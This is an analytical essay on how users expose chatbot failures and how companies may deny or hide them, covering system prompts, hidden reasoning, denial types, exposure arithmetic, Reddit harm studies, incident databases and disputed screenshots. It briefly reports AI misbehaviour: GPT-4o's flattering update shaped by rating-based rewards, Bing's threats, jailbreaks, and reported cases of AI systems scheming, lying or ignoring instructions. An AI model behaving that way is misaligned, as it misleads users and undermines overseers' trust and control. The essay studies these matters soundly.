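# How public exposure by users limits the hiding of chatbot failures, and what it misses

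## What users can see of a chatbot, and what hiding a failure means

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, and its competitors include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. All of them sometimes give bad answers directly to the public. A person who receives one can copy it, post it and ask the same question again, and so can strangers. When the same model gives the same answer in a test inside the company, only the people running the test see it, and the public learns of it only if the company publishes the result or somebody leaks it.

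Users could see only part of a ChatGPT failure in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. A week later the company published a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. According to that postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had reported before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday 27 April user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Users could see the flattery in their own chat histories, but the public knows about the testers' misgivings only because OpenAI chose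 to publish them.

A very large number of people could see a chatbot fail. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. That probably overstates the number of people, because one person could count several times. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI's own researchers, according to which the company counted accounts and, for visitors who did not log in, browser cookies. Even allowing for this, a fault that reached one weekly user in a million would appear on about a thousand screens a week.

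Public observability is the degree to which people outside a company can see what its chatbot does. Recognition occurs when a user realises that an answer is a failure, which many users who see a bad answer never do. Exposure comes later, when the failure becomes publicly known through users' posts, shared transcripts or the press.

### The layers between a model and its user

The answer on the screen is the last product of several steps, most of which the user cannot inspect.

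The trained model is a huge set of numbers that the developer fixes in training. In the later part of that training, as OpenAI describes it, developers tune the model on examples of ideal responses. They then have it write its own answers, rate these with a mixture of reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The choice and weighting of the signals shape how the chatbot behaves. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users could see the flattery, but nothing on their screens linked it to a reward signal.

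When someone sends a message, the product places a system prompt in front of it, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. A developer can change these instructions much faster than it can replace a model. OpenAI first responded to the flattery with a new system prompt late on the Sunday night, and fully returning to the older model took about a day more. Few companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI did so. xAI had started after unauthorised changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok caused two public incidents.

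Even a published prompt may be incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for current models, which applies in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use versions the company does not publish. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompt for the model Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the chatbot could recite rules for using it. When asked where the rules came from, the chatbot attributed them to extra blocks of instructions for tools, memory and search. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement about unpublished versions.

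Two other mechanisms can act on a message without leaving much trace. Routing sends the message to a different model from the one the user chose. Filters are separate programs that check the message or the answer and can block either. A user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI says its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. The company decides how much of this others can read. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes strict limits. Programmers receive either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. No setting returns the raw text. An encrypted copy accompanies the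 answer, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it when the conversation continues. On several models, a request to spell out the reasoning in the answer may be refused. The blogger McCanna looked for the reasoning in session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had saved to disk, and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text.

| Layer | What it does | What the user can see | What the company can see |
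|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Generates the text | Its effects, unless the developer releases the model itself | The model, its training data and its reward signals |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Usually nothing, sometimes a published part | Every version in full |
| Routing and filters | Pick the model; block messages or answers | Sometimes a notice or a refusal | Which model answered and which filter acted |
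| Reasoning trace | Works towards an answer | The text, a summary or nothing | The full text |
| Displayed answer | Replies to the user | All of it, in that user's own chats | Answers across the whole user base |

The last row matters most for disputes about how common a failure is, because users know their own conversations while the company holds everyone's. ChatGPT users can obtain some of the data that OpenAI holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited users who had at least 100 conversations each and agreed to donate their data. The files contained profile details, the user's messages and ChatGPT's responses, the time of each message and the model that answered it, a list of the conversations the user had shared, the responses the user had rated, and uploaded or generated files. OpenAI evidently keeps at least that much, and it can search the records of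 all its users together.

The company can also count how often something happens in its users' conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement in users' conversations, with no human reading the text. The same technique could measure how often a chatbot flatters or misleads users, if the company built and ran a classifier for it.

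Outsiders have only the totals that companies release and the conversations that users donate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, draws on 202,590 conversations, which is large for a donated collection. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would probably not appear in it. An open letter quoted by ITPro complained generally that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and where they fall short.

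### What counts as a failure

A failure, defined broadly, is any chatbot behaviour that misleads, endangers, abuses or poorly serves users, whether or not they notice. The most common example is a false statement, such as an invented court case or a wrong drug dose. Other failures include dangerous instructions and hostile output, such as the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, made to users in 2023. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is also a failure. Loss of quality is the least visible kind, because each answer may still look passable after a company swaps in a weaker model or a technical fault makes the answers worse.

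Some of these failures are much easier than others to recognise from a single screen. Almost anyone can recognise a threat. Spotting an invented court case takes some legal knowledge or the patience to look it up. Users may overlook flattery because it is pleasant. To detect a loss of quality, a user would have to compare today's answers with last month's.

Some bad output appears only because a user deliberately sought it. A jailbreak, for example, is an input written to make a chatbot produce what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. The result is still a failure, since the safeguard did not work, but the company can reply that the user provoked it.

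Other failures never appear on a user's screen. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning traces of several released models during training. It tries to avoid this practice because enough of it could make the traces less useful for monitoring, but it found no clear damage. Nobody chatting with those models could have spotted the mistake. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside the company before or without public release, so the public can't see the model's failures at all. That matters most for frontier risks, the possible severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control.

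The public depends largely on what companies write to learn about what users cannot see. The main regular document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. It covers what the developer thought to test and chose to report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, includes sections on prohibited content, jailbreaks, health questions and the accidental destruction of data.

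### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) studied how people and governments respond to unwelcome knowledge, above all of atrocities. He sorted denials by what the speaker denies. The categories also suit much smaller matters, and Cohen applied them to family secrets and to Bill Clinton's account of his relationship with Monica Lewinsky.

In an invented case, a chatbot tells a user that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, though the mixture gives off toxic gas. The user posts a screenshot, and a reporter asks the company for comment.

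Literal denial means claiming that the failure did not happen. The company replies that its chatbot never gave the answer and that the screenshot is forged.

In interpretive denial, a company admits that the event happened but disputes what it was, for example its cause or how common it is. The company might accept that the text is genuine but say that the user had asked for a deliberately wrong answer to put in a safety quiz.

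In implicatory denial, a company admits both the event and its nature but denies that it matters or calls for action. For example, it agrees that its chatbot gave dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question. But it changes nothing, pointing out that all chatbots make mistakes and that it tells users, in a line under the text box, to check the answers.

As Cohen used the word, a denial may be a deliberate lie, a half-conscious evasion, or a plain statement of fact made in good faith. People do forge screenshots, and the user in the invented case may really have been writing a quiz. So classifying a company's reply does not settle whether it is honest. Exposure can make a false denial hard to sustain by giving outsiders the means to check it, but the three forms need very different checks. Outsiders can check a literal denial by finding out whether the chatbot produced certain words.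 They often need evidence about the system prompt, the routing or how often the chatbot behaves this way across all conversations to check an interpretive denial, and the company holds most of that evidence. An implicatory denial is largely a dispute about what the company owes its users, which a transcript can inform but cannot decide.

A company that loses one argument can also switch to another. Proof that something happened refutes only a flat denial. When Cohen helped to document the torture of Palestinian detainees in the early 1990s, the responses included flat denial, attacks on the researchers' credibility, a milder name for the practice and a moral defence of it.

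### Silence, delay and failure to look

A company can keep a failure from view without denying anything. OpenAI's own account of the sycophancy episode includes three ways of doing this.

Silence means making no statement. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not actively announce it, and its release notes included too little about what had changed. Users who found ChatGPT oddly effusive that weekend had no announcement to explain it. But OpenAI had not told them anything false about the model, and treating every omission as a denial would make it harder to tell which claims outsiders can disprove.

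Delay means disclosing a failure late. In this case the delay was short. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, shared first details early the following week and published the long account on Friday 2 May. A company that found the same fault in a private test would have faced no pressure from public complaints to disclose it this quickly.

Failure to look is the hardest to classify. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. Cohen would count some such cases as denial, because he includes the deliberate choice to avoid unwelcome information, and he describes organisations whose different levels keep themselves uninformed about one another. He also notes that calling "I didn't know" a denial in the strict sense assumes that the speaker did know. OpenAI's account reads more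 like an ordinary gap in testing than a decision to stay ignorant, although it is the company's own version. Either way, a company that has never measured a behaviour can truthfully report that it has no evidence of it. Keeping failure to look separate from denial lets us ask whether users supply the test that the company left out.

Which form of denial does exposure rule out, and for which failures? The bleach answer, an invented example, is easy to expose because the text is short, the danger is obvious and anyone can type the question in again. None of this is true of a gradual loss of quality, and a model deployed only internally has no outside users to expose it.

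## How a bad answer becomes public knowledge

The public learns of a bad answer from users only if the chatbot produces it, a user recognises it as a failure and posts it, and other people notice the post. Most bad answers don't get through every step, and the share lost at each one determines whether a fault becomes public within days or stays hidden for decades.

### The arithmetic of exposure

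Call p the chance that a conversation contains a particular failure, r the chance that the user recognises it, and s the chance that a user who has recognised it posts it. One conversation then leads to a post with probability prs. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance that none of N conversations leads to a post is (1 − prs)^N, so the chance of at least one post is:

1 − (1 − prs)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nprs)

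The approximation on the right, in which e is about 2.718, is very close when prs is tiny. Nprs is the expected number of posts. The chance of at least one post is roughly equal to Nprs when Nprs is far below 1, and reaches 95% when Nprs is 3.

The three illustrative cases below use invented numbers. In each, the failure occurs once in a million conversations, and 1% of the users who recognise it post it.

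| Case | Conversations a day | Users who recognise the failure (r) | Failures a day | Expected posts a day | Chance of at least one post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failure in a public chatbot | 100 million | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 97% within a week |
| Hard-to-spot failure in a public chatbot | 100 million | 0.1% | 100 | 0.001 | 0.7% within a week |
| Obvious failure in a model used only inside the company | 10,000 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1.8% within a year |

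A company that hoped to deny the obvious public failure would probably have less than a week before somebody posted it. The hard-to-spot failure happens just as often, but users post only one in every 100,000 of those bad answers, compared with one in 200 for the obvious failure. The first post appears after nearly three years on average. Inside the company there are so few conversations that the failure occurs only about four times a year. Even the 1.8% is probably too high, because it is calculated as if employees posted as freely as customers.

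Only the product of the four numbers matters. Cutting r by a factor of 500, the only difference between the first two cases, hides a failure as well as cutting the number of users by the same factor would. A chatbot with a very large audience can therefore keep failing in public without anyone complaining.

The company knows N and can estimate p by testing. The other two numbers depend on what users know and choose to do, so their values in the table are guesses, and they surely differ from one failure to another. They may also be correlated with p. If a chatbot misleads mainly people who know little about a subject, the users who receive the bad answers are the ones least able to recognise them, and multiplying the three averages overestimates the number of posts.

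The chance of failure also varies from one message to the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. If n queries have chances p₁ to pₙ, at least one of them produces the behaviour with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Developers' tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear after release. Developers can partly anticipate this risk. In the paper, 86% of the misuse forecasts made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the risk at 90,000 queries.

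They also found that much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to trigger a failure. This affects whether other people can reproduce a failure that a user posts. If one message in a million always triggers a failure, a stranger who copies that message from a post will see the failure too. If instead every message has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the expected number of posts is the same, but the stranger will almost certainly get a normal answer and may suspect a forgery.

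### When failures arrive together

Independence is the weakest assumption in the formula. Users of the same chatbot share a model and a system prompt, so when a company releases a faulty update, many conversations go wrong at once, as happened in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

The obvious failure in the table occurs 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. If all of those failures instead occurred in the week after a bad update, the expected number of posts over the year would still be about 180, but they would all arrive in that week. The chance of seeing a post in a randomly chosen week would fall from 97% to about 2%. The company can put a lone post down to chance or forgery, but that is much harder with 180 complaints about the same thing within days, since they probably have a common cause.

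In the other two cases, bunching cannot raise the chance of at least one post above 0.7% a week and 1.8% a year, as long as the averages hold. This is because the chance of at least one post can never exceed the expected number of posts.

A post also shows other users what to look for and gives them a reason to share their own examples. This raises both r and s, but only after the first post has appeared, and one post can lead to thousands.

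### Users as auditors

Researchers described this kind of collective checking before ChatGPT existed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named it in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, defining it as the ways users detect, understand and question harmful machine behaviour during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases and examined four closely, reading users' discussions alongside news articles and earlier studies. They describe four phases in a typical audit: somebody stumbles on the behaviour, they tell others about it, people propose and test explanations, and the company ideally fixes it, though many audits stop before that point.

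One failure of Twitter's software became public knowledge after a September 2020 tweet about Zoom, which had failed to recognise a Black man's face. His colleague tweeted a picture of the two of them side by side, and Twitter cropped the preview to show only the colleague, who had lighter skin. The colleague flipped the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the cause, so a user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Other users varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tested pictures of dogs.

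Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. After wide press coverage, it announced that it would rely less on the software and give users more control over cropping. The swapped ties are the most instructive detail because a company can base an interpretive denial on an innocent explanation such as the tie, and users had tested that explanation before Twitter needed it.

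The same software had drawn a similar complaint in January 2019, when it cropped the heads off two women in a news site's picture and kept the heads of the two men. Hardly anyone joined in, the complaint got no publicity, and the product did not change. The people who started the two audits had followings of similar size. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020 and how easily users could copy and vary the race tests, but they do not settle on one.

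Two cases involving online ratings suggest that the attention a complaint receives is a poor guide to whether it is true. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid good reviews of firms that declined to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and many lawsuits and much publicity followed, although the suits failed and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site still awarded it 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could reproduce this fault, but guests could not talk to one another on the site, and the case attracted little notice, though the company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

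Shen and colleagues started from cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more. Complaints that faded quickly are mostly missing from their collection, so it can't be used to estimate how often complaints succeed. It does show that users sometimes catch what professional testers miss. The researchers suggest that testers may lack the background to know where to look. They cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

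In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system to test whether users can find more problems with some help. They first watched 11 people look for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and interviewed seven AI industry practitioners. The users did best when they drew on their own lives, for instance by asking for pictures of places where they had lived or occupations they knew, but nearly all of them had to be told to do this.

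The finished system let users compare pictures side by side, see what others had found, write structured reports and check one another's findings. Forty-five people used it over three weeks, and ten practitioners then assessed it, drawing on the users' reports. Deng and colleagues conclude that it helped users notice harms they might otherwise have overlooked, and that practitioners could act on the reports. The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because it relies heavily on participants' opinions of the system. It may also apply less well to chatbots, because long conversations take longer to compare than pictures.

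In a follow-up study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make shopping chatbots fail, both with and without help from other AI programs. The average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Even people who were trying to cause failures rarely managed it without help, which suggests that ordinary exposure owes much to the sheer number of users. When they had help, though, participants often accepted the AI's verdict on what counted as a failure, changing little.

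Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix. A viral post usually helps with neither. It shows one striking failure and omits the thousands of conversations in which the same request went well.

### What people report on Reddit

Most users who complain about AI do so without a researcher asking them to. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh, examined 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A Google language model picked out 575,000 posts that described harm from AI. It then created 12 categories from those posts, without starting from an expert list, and sorted the posts into them. The model fees came to about $3,500, so a university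 group or a newspaper could afford to repeat the analysis if it had the posts.

To test the filter, two researchers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had flagged. They found a precision of 0.70, meaning that 70% of the flagged posts described AI harm, and a recall of 0.97, meaning that the filter caught 97% of the real cases. Those figures suggest that about 400,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts describe AI harm.

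The reported recall is probably too high, however. The scores imply that the filter missed one real case among the 50 unflagged posts checked. The full collection has about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. If one in 50 of those unflagged posts was also a real case, the filter missed roughly 100,000 of them and its true recall was nearer 80%. This estimate relies on a single post and could easily be wrong by a wide margin, but a check of 100 posts can't support a firmer one.

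| Category | Posts | Share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% |
| Made-up or inaccurate output | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% |
| Technical faults and outages | 80,345 | 14% |
| Moderation, bans and lack of appeal | 77,704 | 14% |
| Privacy | 73,815 | 13% |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% |
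| Deceptive content | 45,170 | 8% |
| Other | 21,629 | 4% |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% |
| Copyright | 9,157 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several categories, and almost all posts in the other categories also express frustration. Many of the posts are not about bad chatbot answers. Nearly half of the posts in the bias category come from gig workers complaining about pay and dispatch software, and half of those in the psychological distress category express anxiety about AI in general.

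Within the categories, minor annoyances account for 99,458 posts, while severe mental health crises and the encouragement of self-harm account for 5,393. These counts don't give the true ratio between the two, because a person irritated by a chatbot's wordiness loses nothing by mentioning it on Reddit, while a person in crisis may be in no state to post.

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an expert classification of AI risks into 24 kinds. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The partly covered risks include dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals, and a category in which Reddit users discussed cyberattacks but hardly mentioned weapons. The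 researchers looked again and found some posts about these subjects, but too few to form a category.

The gap exists because people mostly report harms that they experience themselves and can show to others. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. People can take a screenshot of a wrong answer or an account closure notice, but the concentration of power never appears on anyone's screen as an event, and neither do most other frontier risks. So a lack of complaints about such a risk is very weak evidence that the risk is small.

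The comparison also found a harm missing from the experts' list. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts came in bursts, as expected when one decision affects many users at once. The largest bursts came after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, and after it permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The researchers could see the reaction in their data within days.

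Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, so they don't represent the general public. The study also left out comments and posts shorter than 50 words, which excludes screenshots with only a joke for a caption, one of the most natural ways to expose a chatbot. Its numbers therefore reflect what people complain about in longer posts and are weak evidence of what goes viral.

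### How attention selects

Whether a failure becomes widely known depends heavily on which posts people pass on, since a post that nobody reads doesn't expose it. In the table of illustrative cases, the obvious public failure had a 97% chance of producing a post within a week. If only one such post in a hundred attracts any attention, the chance that the failure becomes widely known within the week drops to about 3%.

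*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts written in Reddit's ChatGPT community between December 2022 and November 2025. It treats each post as a sign of what its author found "worth posting about", and cites earlier research which found that novelty and strong emotion often drive that judgement. Posts about uses such as programming and role-playing games declined over the three years. A plausible explanation is that the results no longer surprised people, although some of the discussion may have moved to specialist communities. If surprise matters this much, s must fall as a failure becomes familiar, because users are less likely to post about the hundredth invented court case than the first, even though it may do as much damage.

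The same study shows how public evidence can go unnoticed. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. When run on the old data, the study's monitoring method detects the trend by October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour became a matter of public debate only in April 2025, when an excessively flattering update drew ridicule and alarm. For months the evidence had been spread across thousands of separate posts in a public forum, none newsworthy by itself. Outsiders would have wanted to investigate the rise, although the method had the benefit of hindsight and such posts do not prove that the chatbot was harming anyone.

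People share screenshots for many reasons, few of which involve holding anyone to account. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists humour, commentary, moving material between platforms, and keeping evidence of deleted posts. The paper covers screenshots of social media posts, but the same motives probably apply to screenshots of chatbot answers. Some screenshots circulate only in private messages, where journalists and researchers are unlikely to see them.

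Strange and funny answers will tend to spread further than dull and harmful ones, as two invented examples illustrate. If a chatbot advises a groom to choose a llama as his best man, anyone can see why the answer is funny without an explanation, and it harms nobody. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 30 days to contest an eviction when she has ten, she could lose her home, yet the answer looks like the chatbot's competent ones. How much further the funny answers spread is an open question, because these studies did not follow individual answers from one reader to the next.

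Exposure is still useful despite this kind of selection. A ridiculous answer and a dangerous one can have the same cause, and ridicule may push a company into fixing both. But people are misled when they treat the most famous failures as a representative sample and conclude that chatbots are mainly silly.

### What incident databases inherit

Posts soon drop out of view, so researchers and regulators turn to incident databases, which keep a lasting record of harm involving AI. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Volunteers submit reports to the first, and human editors review them. The second uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. Most of the volunteers' submissions are also news articles, so both databases mostly draw on incidents that journalists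 have already covered.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into an incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm and attribute it to AI. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. The losses at these steps multiply, just as p, r and s do. In the paper's examples, a database is likely to include an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and draws a statement from the company, but likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

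Even among reported incidents, a few people's habits shape the record. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) estimates that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the database, and almost all the reports are in English. One prolific contributor described to the researchers searching for more articles about an incident until the articles contained nothing new or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure even of how much attention it received.

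Incident databases are also skewed by geography. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in a third collection, AIAAIC, came from the United States, followed by Britain with 6.5%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small firm's chatbot in Vietnam could behave far worse than ChatGPT without any of its failures being recorded there.

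Public reporting also misses harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from these three collections. Growing dependence on a chatbot and gradual persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report, so the study probably undercounts both. Every incident came to light through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none included a child's own account.

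Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how much the AI Incident Database misses. They estimated that in 2025, about 4 million conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The database held 12 matching entries for that year. Six concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or stories that covered many cases at once, including one that reported figures OpenAI had published.

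The 4 million is a rough estimate, extrapolated to every other chatbot from OpenAI's statements about how many users show signs of suicidal intent and how often its models respond badly. Even if it is ten times too high, the true number is still far larger than the six individual cases. A count of incidents also can't separate worse behaviour from heavier use or a greater willingness to report. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the number of relevant conversations tripled while the number that went wrong rose by only about two thirds, so a chatbot had become less likely to respond harmfully in any one conversation.

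Some researchers now search users' posts directly instead of relying on news reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use transcripts that people have posted online to look for AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with their users' wishes. This method doesn't depend on journalists, but somebody still has to recognise the behaviour and post it. When the results enter a database, many cases can also become a single entry. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its monitor with an AI-written summary, concerns more than 300 cases from July 2026 in which AI systems had reportedly lied, ignored instructions or otherwise escaped their users' control, so a count of entries would include them all as one.

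## What a screenshot can and cannot prove

Users who post a chatbot's bad answer often attach a screenshot as proof. The image shows words on a screen, but not whether the model wrote them, what the user typed earlier, or how often other people would get the same answer. A company can dispute any of these points, sometimes with good reason.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Forging a screenshot takes about a minute. Web browsers include tools that let anyone change the text of a page on their own screen, so a forger can open a real conversation, replace the answer and capture the result. The fonts and layout look right because only the words have changed. Inspecting the image for signs of editing turns up nothing, because the forger edited the page before capturing it.

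A real answer can also mislead when the user crops out what led to it, such as a request for a deliberately wrong answer. Even a screenshot of the entire conversation can leave out some instructions. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all of their chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. If a user used these to request dangerously wrong answers and the chatbot obeyed, the screenshot would show an innocent question and an alarming reply.

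Cropping can remove part of the answer too. In May 2024 people shared examples of Google telling them, in bold type, to clean a washing machine with chlorine bleach and white vinegar, which can create harmful chlorine gas when combined. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) pointed out that the instructions in smaller type were to clean with one and then the other. The bold line was still badly worded, but a screenshot of it alone makes the answer look worse than it was.

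Answers also vary between tries, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a certain bad answer 5% of the time, a sceptic who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Variation can also make a rare failure look common, since a user may ask a hundred times and post only the one bad answer.

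Finally, the company may change the product before anyone repeats the test. After that, no number of new tests can show how the old version behaved.

For these reasons, a successful repetition is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose half of the screenshots in circulation are genuine, and a genuine answer reappears in half of all attempts. If a reader tries once and gets the same strange answer, the screenshot is almost certainly real. A normal answer lowers the probability only from 50% to 33%, and by less if the company may already have removed the strange one.

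### What makes the evidence stronger

A screen recording is harder to forge than a still image, since it can show the user typing the question and the answer appearing. A forger could still build an imitation of the chatbot's page and record that. The recording also leaves out any custom instructions unless the user opens the settings while recording.

Shared links are much harder to forge than screenshots because the company hosts the page. Anyone who opens a link to a ChatGPT conversation sees a copy on OpenAI's own website, so OpenAI could hardly claim that ChatGPT never produced the words. But OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can share a single response without the messages around it, and that viewers never see the user's custom instructions. OpenAI could therefore still suggest that the user set the answer up.

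The links have practical limits too. They are anonymous by default. The person who made a link can delete it, so a reporter needs to save a copy. Only members of a company's ChatGPT workspace can open links created there. But viewers can ask follow-up questions by continuing a shared conversation in a separate private chat, and researchers can collect the links as data.

Some chatbots post their replies publicly, including the ones that are failures. xAI's Grok, for example, replies to users from its own account on the social network X, where anyone can see who posted the text.

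Independent repetition guards against both forgery and hidden instructions, provided that the people repeating the test use their own accounts with custom instructions turned off. It is most useful when they record the date, the exact wording and the total number of attempts, including those that produced a normal answer, because without that total nobody can estimate how common the failure is.

Company logs could settle most disputes over screenshots, since they cover every user's conversations, but the company usually decides whether to search them and what to publish. When Google disputed a set of famous screenshots in 2024, it published its conclusions but not the records behind them.

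### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

On 14 May 2024 Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. An AI Overview is a summary, written by a language model, that appears at the top of the search results. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the model works from web pages that Google's search finds, and the summary links to them.

Within about a week, users were posting screenshots of absurd answers. In the most famous, Google suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the suggestion to an old joke on Reddit. Another overview recommended eating at least one rock a day for vitamins and minerals, advice that came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Other screenshots showed answers saying that Barack Obama was the first Muslim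 president and that Andrew Jackson graduated from college in 2005.

At least some of this was easy to verify. The journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* that he had confirmed the rocks answer himself. His report is much better evidence than a stranger's screenshot because he put his name to it and other people could try the same search.

But people were also competing to share the most outlandish answer, and some of them faked answers. One widely shared screenshot appeared to show Google responding to a search about depression by suggesting that the user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times initially reported the result as real, then published a correction on 24 May after a Google spokeswoman said that the result was fake and had never appeared. Four days later, The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, was still listing the bridge suggestion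 among the advice users had received. Quartz described the answer as real in the same article that reported Google's denial.

The fake fooled professional journalists, and others repeated it even after a major newspaper published a correction. Newton's explanation was that once Google was really telling people to eat rocks, almost any screenshot seemed plausible.

In one of Google's first responses, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that many of the examples were uncommon queries, and that others "were doctored" or were ones "we couldn't reproduce". Google's failure to reproduce an answer is only weak evidence that the screenshot was doctored, because answers vary a lot and some had been disappearing from the product.

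Business Insider, citing The Verge, reported that some of Google's strange answers had started to disappear after people shared them. A Google spokesperson said the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews for certain queries under its content policies. The rocks answer was gone by the time Newton wrote about the episode, so anyone who first searched for it that day could have wrongly concluded that the screenshots were fake.

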